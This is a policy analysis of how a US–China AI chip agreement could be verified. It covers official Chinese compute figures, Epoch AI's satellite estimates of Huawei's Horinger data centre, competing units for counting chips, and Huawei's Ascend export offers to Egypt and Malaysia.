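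| Date | Official AI compute | In H100s at 1 PFLOPS each | Outside estimate for chips inside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | 0.79 million | About 1.35 million, interpolated |
| December 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.59 million | 1.8 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | 2.2 million | None for that date |

The December figure comes from the National Data Administration, and CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports it without a precision. It must be 16-bit, because an 8-bit figure would equal only half as much computing power at 16-bit, and China would then have added almost nothing in half a year when Huawei shipped hundreds of thousands of chips. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) gives the June 2026 figure as 16-bit and 177% higher than a year earlier, which matches the 788 EFLOPS figure for June 2025.

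The official total rose by about 800,000 H100s in the second half of 2025, while the outside estimates rose by only about 450,000. Some of the official growth was therefore probably existing chips that officials had not counted before, which would fit with the platform having linked only ten provinces that summer. The reported growth also surprised market researchers at IDC, who had expected China to reach 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of the year. The next reported increase, about 600,000 H100s in the first half of 2026, is easier to explain because Huawei's 572,000 chips would account for some 340,000 of it.

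These comparisons are rough. ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips alone spans more than a million H100e, and a delivered chip can wait months to be installed. But the official series has moved closer to the outside count as its coverage has improved, which suggests that officials are trying to measure actual computing capacity. The series would be a reasonable starting point for a declaration. The gap remaining in December, about 200,000 H100e, is smaller than the estimated stock of smuggled chips.

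### What Epoch AI measured at Horinger

Outside observers can use satellite images to check such figures one site at a time. Epoch AI updated its study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, on 6 November 2026. It estimated that the site had 170 megawatts of IT power (the power available to the computers themselves) and 81,000 H100e.

Epoch AI used seven high-resolution satellite images, along with company and local government announcements. The images show the ground being cleared in October 2023 and separate buildings going up in three zones. Only two of the zones have enough cooling equipment for AI chips. To judge when a building had started operating, the analysts looked for spinning fans on its cooling towers, water vapour above the towers, and cars parked outside. Satellites often record colours a moment apart, so a spinning fan appears as a coloured smear.

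| Date | What Epoch AI saw or assumed | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First building complete, fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second building complete, fans turning, cars outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third building complete, fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 | Fourth building, assuming three months to fit servers | 216 MW | 104,000 |
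| February 2028 | Fifth building, from typical construction times | 351 MW | 141,000 |

To estimate the number of chips from an image, analysts can first measure the cooling equipment directly. A model then converts its size into the heat it can remove, and that heat into electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a site's total power at about 1.3 times its IT power. The 170 megawatts is therefore an estimate, but it has a physical basis because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat.

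The number of H100e depends much more on assumptions, because satellite images don't show what is in the racks. Epoch AI assumed a mixture of Ascend 910B and 910C chips, because Huawei owns the site and those were the chips available. It also assumed that about 76% of the racks were full, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. If the racks were as empty as those in the three clusters that Hanso mentions, the site would hold about half as much compute.

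Changing the chips matters even more. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a data centre's total power is roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Using that rule, and supposing that other chips took up the whole 170 megawatts, gives these results:

| Chips in the racks | IT power per H100e | Compute at 170 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B and 910C (Epoch AI's assumption) | 2.1 kW | 81,000 H100e |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.1 kW | About 160,000 H100e |
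| Nvidia B200 | 0.6 kW | About 275,000 H100e |

Huawei is unlikely to have filled its own flagship site with smuggled B200s, but the assumption that a site's chips are all Huawei's is weaker where Huawei is not the owner. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger centre in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100e and 221 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that its chips are all Ascend 910Cs. ByteDance, which may own and use them, rents large numbers of Nvidia chips abroad and would have good reason to want some in China.

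The Horinger study can also be compared with a local official figure. 廉 (2026), in a June article on the national statistics bureau's website, put Hohhot's computing power at more than 125,000 PFLOPS, 96% of it for AI. If that was measured at 16-bit precision, the AI portion equals about 120,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site had the equivalent of 41,000 H100s at the time, or about a third of that. The figures are compatible, since telecom operators and banks also have centres in the Horinger cluster, but an outsider would have to study each of those centres to check the city's total. The Huawei and VNET sites together account for about 9% of the national total reported for June 2026.

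### Finding a site that nobody has announced

Horinger was easy to find because its builders held an official ceremony. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, databases and social media among the main ways the organisation discovers sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also tested satellite monitoring on two well-known sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates. Both publications show that outsiders can measure a data centre once they know where it is. Intelligence agencies can search much larger areas, but they would still have to distinguish an AI centre from thousands of other buildings with cooling towers.

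China's less efficient chips make that search easier. According to Epoch AI's figures, Horinger needs nearly twice as much power for each H100e as a site using H100s. The 39,000 H100e needed to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three months would draw about 82 megawatts of IT power with Horinger's chips and 42 megawatts with H100s. The site would therefore need twice the cooling equipment and a larger grid connection.

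Newer Huawei chips may not do much to change this. Epoch AI expects the fifth Horinger building to use Ascend 950s and to add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. Some of that power may be for racks that stay empty. Export controls push China towards its own chips, but by restricting chipmaking machines they have also helped to keep those chips inefficient, which keeps China's data centres easier to spot. That advantage would fade if SMIC got better machines, whether as part of an agreement or by making its own.

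Overhead imagery would still miss clusters of a few hundred H100e, which are enough for a training run at the MIRI draft's ceiling, because they would draw less than a megawatt even with Horinger's chips. China's own registration rule, which starts at 250 kilowatts, would cover many of them.

National electricity statistics cannot replace observation of individual sites. Chinese computing facilities used 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.6% of the country's consumption, according to 中国电子报 (2026). That is an average of 19 gigawatts. A million undeclared H100e running at full load on Horinger's chips would need about 2.7 gigawatts with cooling, or 14% of that average. The facilities' electricity use has been growing by more than 10% a year, so a hidden stock as large as Huawei's entire 2026 output could be mistaken for little more than a year's ordinary growth.

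An owner could also make a site harder to assess from satellite images, for example by cooling it with river water, putting equipment under a roof or spreading chips among ordinary data centres. SALT II banned deliberate concealment that impeded checks by satellite, and a chip agreement could do the same for cooling equipment and power lines. The agreement could also provide better data for the weakest parts of Epoch AI's calculation. If Beijing shared the electricity readings that its energy inspectors take, nobody would need to estimate a site's power use from its cooling equipment. An inspector would still have to open some racks to identify the chips, and at Horinger that would narrow a range of 81,000 to 275,000 H100e to a single count.

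## Choosing a unit when the two sides run different chips

An inspector who opens the racks at Horinger can count Huawei's chips, and a Chinese inspector in Tennessee can count Nvidia's. To hold both countries to one limit, the governments also have to agree how many Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip.

Suppose China declares 100,000 Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's newest chip for training and for running finished models. Each is about half as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, so together they equal about 50,000 H100 equivalents. But each 950DT moves 4 terabytes of data a second between its memory and its processor, compared with about 3.35 for the H100, so by that measure the same chips equal 119,000 H100s. Grunewald's forecast of China's AI chip purchases in 2026 shows a similar gap. The purchases will equal 320,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300s for training models, but 670,000 for running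 them.

### Chips, operations and processing performance

Chips are the easiest thing for inspectors to count, but a chip count doesn't measure how powerful each one is, and "chip" can mean either a die or a package. Nvidia first called its next rack system the NVL144, counting dies, and then renamed it the NVL72, counting packages of two dies each. In his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's chairmen, said that Huawei's largest system would have 56.8 times as many processors as that Nvidia system. He was comparing Huawei's packages, which also contain two compute dies, with Nvidia's single dies. Counting either packages or dies for both systems gives a ratio of about 114.

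The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the exact formula for total processing performance (TPP) in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C) all of a chip's processing units together can do each second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

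A 950DT does 500 trillion of these steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 500 × 8 = 8,000, compared with about 15,800 for the H100. The 100,000 Ascends therefore have a combined TPP of 800 million, about as much as 50,500 H100s. H100e is essentially TPP on a more convenient scale, but it has no legal definition and analysts calculate it in slightly different ways.

The American formula uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. That is reasonable when the regulator can punish the manufacturer for lying. Under a treaty that used the same formula, Huawei's published figures would determine how much of China's quota each Ascend chip used, which would give the company a reason to understate them.

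Total training FLOP doesn't account for the hardware used, the compute used to run models, or the gains in training efficiency that weaken any fixed limit. The European Union's AI Act counts an operation on 4-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers. At a third of their rated speed, the 100,000 950DTs would finish 10^26 operations in about five weeks using 8-bit numbers. If they run half as fast with 16-bit numbers, as the H100 does, the same number of operations would take about ten weeks.

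### Number formats

FP16, FP8 and FP4 are formats that store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. FP16 has 65,536 possible bit patterns, FP8 has 256 and FP4 has 16, so the shorter formats round more coarsely. They also need smaller circuits and less memory, and halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. Developers used to train mostly in 16-bit formats and now do some training in FP8. They use FP4 mainly to run finished models.

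A unit fixed in one format favours chips that have circuits for it. Huawei's older 910C has no FP8 circuits, according to the list of formats in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 in FP16. ChinaTalk counts about 650,000 of the Huawei chips in China as 499,000 H100e. If the unit were fixed in FP8, a 910C would have to do the work at its 16-bit speed, and the same chips would count as only about 250,000 H100e.

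A unit defined in FP4 would double the 950DT's count in H100 equivalents. The H100 has no FP4 circuits, so it does 4-bit work at its 8-bit speed of about 2 PFLOPS. The 950DT also reaches 2 PFLOPS in FP4, so 100,000 of them would count as about 101,000 H100s.

TPP removes much of this distortion because it multiplies speed by bit length, but a designer can still favour one format. Huawei's 2025 plans gave the next-generation Ascend 960 a speed of 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 in FP4. In September 2026, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the 960PR's FP4 speed would be twice what people had expected. If that means 8 PFLOPS in FP4 and still 2 in FP8, the chip's TPP is 32,000 at 4 bits but 16,000 at 8. The American rule would use the higher figure, although a developer training in FP8 would get only half of it.

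Huawei has also invented its own formats. According to Xu, its HiF8 format is nearly as precise as FP16 and about as fast as FP8. Washington could argue that HiF8 operations should count as 16-bit, which would double the 950DT's TPP to 16,000 and make it equal to an H100. The American definition avoids that dispute because it counts a format's bits, regardless of its precision.

Export officials have replaced their unit of computing performance several times as computers changed. During the Cold War they used the Processing Data Rate, a measure of bits processed. Its definitions had evolved over 15 to 20 years by the time NIST, the American standards institute, reviewed them. A later unit gave cheap computers built from ordinary microprocessors the same rating as specialised scientific machines. The Federal Register notice *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*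 (2006) records that an interagency group found this unit "unable to keep up with advances in computer architecture".

Its replacement in 2006, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI has since made arithmetic on shorter numbers important. The longest format that Huawei lists for the 950DT has 32 bits, so 100,000 of these chips would barely count under the 2006 unit.

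### Memory bandwidth

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read from memory the parts of the model it is using. If those parts take up 50 gigabytes, a 950DT can read them 80 times a second and an H100 67 times. Faster arithmetic would not help, because the processor would only spend longer waiting for data. Training involves more arithmetic for each byte read, so the H100's faster arithmetic matters more there. Reinforcement learning needs both fast memory and fast arithmetic, because the model has to write many answers and then learn from them.

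TPP does not distinguish between the 950DT and the 950PR, but the 950PR has slower memory, and 100,000 of those chips would equal only 48,000 H100s by memory bandwidth.

The H20 shows how much a chip designer can gain from this omission. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to about 224,000 H100e. Each H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, so measured by bandwidth they equal almost 1.8 million H100s, eight times the H100e figure.

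Washington has since added a limit on memory bandwidth. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes a second. The rule still measures volume in TPP alone, and a company can sell China at most half as much total TPP of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States.

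The choice between arithmetic and bandwidth will matter more as Huawei improves its memory. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the next training chip, due in early 2027, with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, 2.4 times the 950's. Measured by bandwidth, Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's 2028 output with Chinese memory rises from about 1% of Nvidia's to 3.2%.

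### Systems of thousands of chips

Huawei's 950 SuperPoD can link 8,192 chips, which together have a TPP of about 66 million, more than five times what the November rule treats as "significant" compute. Its FP4 arithmetic speed is about that of 17 Nvidia racks with 72 B300s each. A limit on the computing power of individual chips would allow the whole system if a 950DT fell under it.

The older American limits on individual chips have the same gap. CSET explains that exporters must add up the TPP of everything on one circuit board, which stops them from splitting a powerful chip into several weak ones, but boards connected by cable count separately. CSET also describes how Nvidia avoided the first controls, in 2022, which restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data. Nvidia reduced that speed in its chips for China, and the US government dropped the test in 2023.

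Limits on whole systems need a definition of a system. *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026) describes a 950 SuperPoD with 1,024 chips, and the full version joins eight groups of that size through another layer of switches. Huawei could stay under a limit of 2,000 chips per system by installing the groups separately and adding the switches that join them later. It already commonly sells Ascends in systems below that limit. According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its earlier systems of up to 384 chips by September, compared with just over 300 a year before.

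Governments could define a system as all the chips that exchange data faster than some agreed rate. In Nvidia's current racks, each of the 72 chips can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others at the same time, but only about 100 to chips in other racks, so the edge of the system is clear. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes a second for each 950 chip, counting both directions. Epoch AI notes that this figure covers each chip's connection to the network, and that traffic between distant chips may have to queue at shared switches. Inspectors would need to measure how much data can pass between the two halves of the system when every chip is busy, which Huawei does not publish.

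### Power and software

Inspectors can read electricity use from a meter without knowing anything about the chips. Huawei's next building at Horinger is estimated to need 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, though that may be high. At that rate, 100,000 950DTs would need about 180 megawatts of IT power, enough to run about 165,000 H100s. A cap in megawatts would therefore allow more compute to the side with the more efficient chips, which at present are Nvidia's.

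None of these units measures the speed developers get from a chip, which depends heavily on software. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. If developers got a quarter of the rated speed from Ascends and a third from Nvidia's chips, the 50,500 H100e of Ascends in the example would do the work of about 38,000 H100e of Nvidia chips.

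A treaty could count Ascends at less than their rated speed. The 2006 formula did something similar, multiplying a processor's speed by 0.9 or 0.3 depending on its type, based on how much of the rated speed scientists could use in practice. But Huawei has published most of CANN's code, and Chinese developers have strong reasons to improve it. Better software would immediately make every Ascend in China more useful, so a discount agreed in 2027 could be badly out of date by 2028. Rated speed overstates what Ascends can do today, but it is a better guide to what they could do during a ten-year treaty.

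### What each side would want

If both countries had the same ceiling, each would prefer a unit in which its own chips used up little of it. The table shows how many Nvidia chips the United States could have under a ceiling exactly large enough for 100,000 950DTs.

| Unit of the ceiling | H100s allowed | B300s allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| TPP | 50,500 | 14,800 |
| FP4 speed | 101,000 | 14,800 |
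| Memory bandwidth | 119,000 | 50,000 |
| IT power | About 165,000 | About 85,000 |

Washington would do best with a chip count, which treats a B300 as equal to a 950DT even though the B300 has nearly seven times the FP4 speed. A limit on electrical power would be almost as good for Washington. Beijing would do best with TPP, the unit American officials wrote for their own export controls. American negotiators might therefore argue against TPP while Chinese negotiators defend it, even though Beijing has spent three years denouncing it as part of the chip controls.

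The choice should also depend on the purpose of the limit. Governments that mainly fear the training of more powerful models should put more weight on arithmetic. If they fear that a rival could run millions of AI agents at once, bandwidth is the better measure, and China's stock looks more than twice as large by bandwidth as by arithmetic.

A freeze at present levels would reduce the dispute at first, because each country could keep the chips it had, whichever unit was used. The unit would matter again as soon as countries replaced old chips. If China had to keep the TPP of its 100,000 950DTs constant, it could replace them with 50,000 960DTs, using the FP8 speed in Huawei's 2025 plans. The new chips' total memory bandwidth would be a fifth higher, so China could run more copies of a model without exceeding the limit.

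### Tons and warheads

Arms control treaties have used units known to be inexact. The naval powers at the Washington conference of 1921–22 agreed to compare ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with crew, ammunition and food but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Leaving out fuel suited navies that had to cross oceans, because they could carry more of it without using up their tonnage quotas. The treaty also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, so that no country could use its whole quota on a few very large ships.

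Even with an agreed unit, governments could lie about weight. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers of the 1930s at 8,500 tons each, at least a thousand tons less than they weighed. Inspectors might have caught this, but the treaty did not provide for inspections.

START I counted each missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads, which the two governments had agreed for its type. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although it could carry a dozen or more bombs. Most American bombers with such missiles counted as ten, although they could carry up to twenty. Both sides accepted the discounts for bombers partly because bombers are too slow for a surprise attack and partly because inspectors could count aircraft much more easily than the weapons inside them.

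A chip agreement could similarly include a table giving each type of chip a fixed value in H100s. Inspectors would then need only to identify and count the chips. Negotiators would argue over whether a 950DT was worth 0.5 or 1.2 H100s, but only once, before inspections began.

### A rule that both could use

Each government would need to be able to check the values itself. The January rule on exports to China already requires independent American laboratories to test a sample from every shipment and confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed. Under a treaty, each country's laboratory could choose and test samples of the other's chips. The tests should measure the hardware's maximum speed, because an owner could easily make a chip look weak by running an AI model on it inefficiently.

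The table would need frequent revision, since Huawei plans a new generation of chips every year. A joint commission could make these revisions without reopening the treaty. It should give each new type of chip a provisional value until it agrees on a permanent one, and set that value high so that the manufacturer gains nothing by delaying the tests. The commission should also add new number formats as designers invent them.

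Chip designers will still try to exploit whatever the unit doesn't measure, as Nvidia did with the H20. The governments could make this harder by rating each chip by both TPP and memory bandwidth and using the higher value. An H20 or a 950DT would then count as 1.2 H100s, a 950PR as 0.5, and a B300 as 3.4 because of its TPP. A ceiling large enough for 100,000 950DTs would allow the United States about 35,000 B300s, which is more than Beijing would offer if the unit were TPP alone and fewer than Washington would get if it were bandwidth alone. The agreement would still need a separate limit on linked systems, since Huawei could otherwise build ever larger SuperPoDs within the same total.

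## Huawei's chip exports and the prospect of two supply blocs

A ceiling on the chips inside China and the United States would not cover the chips their companies sell elsewhere. Until recently, nearly all of those chips were American designs. Huawei has been trying since 2025 to sell its Ascend chips abroad. If it succeeds, governments will have a second supplier when Washington denies them chips or attaches burdensome conditions.

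### What Huawei has offered, and what it has delivered

In May 2025 a deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, said Malaysia would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend units by 2026. Her office withdrew the remark a day later, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascends in Malaysia. The same year Huawei offered a couple of thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. It offered its second-best model because it was making too few of its best, the 910C. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei had still not completed a sale abroad by late August 2026.

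Huawei made its most detailed offer that month to Egypt. It proposed to send 1,408 Ascend 950s for a training cloud and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for running models, and to finish building within a year. The centres would support the Egyptian military, surveillance and a national population database, according to *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026). The US State Department began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

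Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September, and soon after he left, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre based on Nvidia technology (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). A billion dollars would not buy nearly enough Nvidia chips to use 200 megawatts, so the sum probably covers the buildings or a first stage. The project is also far larger than the government data centres Huawei bid for, and may not determine who builds those.

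In September, Malaysia was again considering Huawei's chips. Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth two billion ringgit ($494 million) but had signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*. Malaysia would be the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. One person familiar with the discussions said the government regarded the choice as purely commercial (Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*). In Latin America, Huawei is only studying whether to put Ascend chips in its own cloud data centres, and its regional cloud chief would not give a date (Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

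So there are several offers and one withdrawn announcement, but no confirmed delivery. Some deliveries could have gone unnoticed. In September Huawei said it had more than 370 customers for its linked systems, but AsiaOne reports that the company did not name them.

The most likely reason for the short list is that Huawei has few chips to spare. It admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand, and it recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight component supplies, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, of which about 320,000 will be 950DTs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of that expected output.

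| Deal | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's offer to Egypt | 2,008 Ascends | 1,000 |
| Malaysia's national project, if half the budget bought 910Cs at $25,000 each | 10,000 Ascends | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia | 160,000 Ascends | 81,000 |
| American licences of November 2025 for two Gulf companies, G42 and HUMAIN | Up to 70,000 Nvidia Blackwells | 240,000 |

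### Selling computing power and keeping the chips

Huawei can also serve foreign customers without exporting chips. In mid-November a one-billion-yuan ($150 million) cluster of 950DTs opened in Shantou, on the south coast, beside a landing station for undersea cables. Foreign users send data to the cluster and receive a model's answers, an arrangement the Chinese industry calls "token export" (ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026)). On 30 November Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers overseas. It also advertises the service for training, with systems designed to keep a run going for 40 days, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

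Chips that stay in Shantou are easier to govern than chips in Cairo. China would declare them and count them towards its ceiling, and the operator could cut off a customer. But American export law gives Washington no say over who rents them. An agreement would need to cover customers as well as chips. Otherwise, a developer from a country outside the agreement could train on a Chinese cluster under weaker supervision than a Chinese developer would face.

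Remote access suits some buyers better than others. A start-up in Brazil may not care where its model runs, but Malaysia wants to keep sensitive government data in the country, so its national project can't use a cluster in Guangdong.

### How third countries could undo a limit

If an agreement limited China to four million H100e on its own territory, Huawei could still ship another million to Malaysia, where a Chinese cloud company would run them for customers in Shanghai. China could then use five million while truthfully declaring four. This would be ordinary business, since ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies already rented more than a third of their compute abroad at the end of 2025. American companies could do the same in the Gulf.

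Counting chips by the nationality of their owner would close that gap, but Ascend chips owned by a Malaysian state company wouldn't count against anyone's quota. Counting each chip against the country whose company made it would miss very few chips as long as two countries supply nearly all of them, and inspectors could do the counting at the factory. But then every Nvidia chip sold to France would use up part of the American quota. The MIRI draft treaty would instead have members refuse most chip sales to non-members, but this fails as soon as one of the two suppliers sells to them anyway.

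How much exports of this size matter depends on where the limit is set. At a third of their rated speed, the 1,408 chips in Egypt's proposed training cloud would take about seven weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's proposed treaty, and more than thirteen years to reach 10^26. Governments that fear only the largest models could ignore such exports for some time, but a treaty as strict as MIRI's would have to cover Egypt from the day the chips arrived.

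### What happens to the conditions on American chips

Washington attaches conditions to many chip sales. The licences for G42 and HUMAIN required security measures and reports to the Commerce Department, and the Chip Security Act would add location checks. Buyers will accept such conditions as long as complying is easier than switching to Huawei. Washington can demand a lot for now because switching is still hard. It takes about seven of Huawei's 950DTs to match the rated processing power of one Nvidia B300, Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, and nobody outside China knows when an order would arrive.

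The November rule's condition instead concerns the buyer's customers. A Malaysian data centre equipped with Ascends could rent them to Chinese companies without the licence that Nvidia chips would require. The first large foreign deployment of Ascends could therefore be in a Johor data centre with Chinese customers and little demand from Malaysians. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the new restrictions would hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up its own alternatives, ServerNews reports. Huawei could not fill the gap soon, though, because the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad exceeds Huawei's entire output for 2026.

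A rival supplier can also improve a buyer's terms without selling anything. An offer of 2,008 chips was enough to prompt the State Department to act on Egypt's behalf. Adeli writes that in July the Commerce Department moved the United Arab Emirates into the licensing group for close American allies. That would be a far bigger concession, but Adeli's post relies on secondary sources.

In an interview published on 24 November, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said it was fair for Washington to forbid American companies in Malaysia to export to China, and that his government would respect the rule. But he said it "will not preclude our decision to work with the Chinese", according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026). If other governments take the same line, American conditions will still govern American chips but not the Chinese chips used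 in the same countries.

### Washington's answer

The American government has tried to discourage buyers of Ascend chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using the 910B, 910C or 910D could break American export law. It argued that Huawei had probably had the chips made with American technology and without the necessary licences, and the law forbids knowingly dealing in goods made in breach of the rules. China's commerce ministry replied that anybody who helped to enforce the warning could be breaking Chinese law against foreign sanctions. According to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*, the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the national project. It could in principle get into trouble with the United States for buying the chips and with China for publicly refusing them.

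As Stan points out, no government has yet openly defied the warning, so nobody knows how Washington would punish one. It could bar Telekom Malaysia from buying American technology, but that would hurt a friendly country and push its data centres further towards Huawei.

Washington has also tried to make American technology more attractive to foreign buyers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help groups of American companies sell complete AI systems abroad, including chips, cloud services, models and security, with support from government lenders. That December the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power, whose early signatories included Japan and South Korea. The declaration does not commit its signatories to common conditions on chip sales, which a supplier group would need.

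The November rule works against this sales campaign. It newly covers Malaysia and four other countries and, Morrison Foerster notes, restores licence requirements for a longer list that includes Egypt. Because the rule exempts American companies, Microsoft could receive Nvidia chips in Johor without a licence, while Telekom Malaysia would have to apply for one. The heavier burden therefore falls on national AI projects, which governments want so that they own the machines. In announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security restated its commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

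### What Beijing offers

Huawei leads a campaign, backed by Beijing, to export Chinese AI technology of every kind. In its official documents, the government promises developing countries better access to computing power, and it can make such offers through the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. So far, most of these exports have been software and services. Anyone can download the leading Chinese models and run them on Nvidia chips.

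Lee found that Chinese technology deals in the Middle East and North Africa were in effect "broader than deep". Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have signed dozens of agreements since 2018, many for surveillance and smart cities, but few have published terms. The largest contract with a published value was a $206 million joint venture in 2022 involving SenseTime, a facial recognition company. That sum would buy perhaps a few thousand advanced chips.

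Beijing's advantage is that its offer comes without Washington's conditions. Beijing may add conditions of its own, since Huawei would maintain the machines and supply their replacements, and a government that had built its records around them would find it hard to switch suppliers. These arrangements would not let an outside inspector see what the machines were doing.

### If the two suppliers undercut each other

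Armed drones are a recent precedent. For years the United States refused to sell its large armed drones to most of the Middle East, citing an agreement among exporters to restrain sales of missiles and similar weapons. China, which had not joined the agreement, sold armed drones to Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Jordan, among others. The American drones were better, but these buyers found the Chinese ones good enough. In 2020 the United States reinterpreted the agreement so that it could sell more freely, and gave competition from China as a reason.

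AI chips could go the same way if Huawei had chips to spare, buyers could run their software on them fairly easily, and American companies could point to lost orders. Nvidia would then complain to Congress that its customers had to report the location of every chip and Huawei's did not. The United States would probably drop location checks and customer rules before performance limits, because those checks and rules annoy friendly buyers the most. For now, only the shortage of Ascends clearly prevents this, though the difficulty of moving software to Huawei's chips would also slow it.

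### If they agree common conditions

Nuclear suppliers were also undercutting each other when India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The following year, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the US government would not let American companies offer. France had agreed to sell a reprocessing plant to South Korea. But by then the main exporters, including the Soviet Union, were meeting in London to work out common guidelines, which became those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. South Korea gave up its purchase in early 1976 under American pressure, and in 1978 France backed out of a similar sale to Pakistan.

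Moscow and Washington could agree because both feared new nuclear states more than they wanted the export business. An equivalent for AI would be a fear that a third country, or a group inside it, would train a model able to do great damage. *Qiushi*'s essay on AI escaping human control suggests that Beijing could come to share that fear. The 2,008 chips in Egypt are too few to justify it.

The nuclear exporters' rules applied to countries outside their group, but Washington's most important condition on AI chips is that they should not serve China, which Beijing cannot accept. A common set of conditions would have to leave that out and cover only matters on which the two governments have the same interest. For example, each could report its large sales to the other, sell only to buyers that declare their clusters and let inspectors count the chips, and forbid resale without permission.

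Beijing has the legal means to impose such terms. It already licenses exports of rare earths, and at the start of December TechNode listed new Chinese controls on certain robots. Given its complaints about the H20, Beijing would probably not accept location signals sent to American servers, but inspectors from a third country could count chips without such signals.

Suppliers would also find ways around common rules. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and later agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept inspection of all its nuclear sites. China argued that an earlier agreement covered the new reactors. The other members complained, but the reactors went ahead.

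### How close exports are to mattering

The order Huawei offered Egypt is about 0.1% of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects it to make this year, so even during a shortage Beijing can supply a few prominent customers for political reasons. A hundred orders of that size would take about 13% of the year's chips, a noticeable loss for Huawei's customers in China.

Bernstein expects a chip surplus by 2028, which would leave Huawei looking for buyers abroad. Epoch AI's much lower forecast for that year implies that Chinese customers would buy all the chips. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, if Huawei exported a tenth of its output, it would send more compute abroad in a year than Chinese companies were renting there at the end of 2025.

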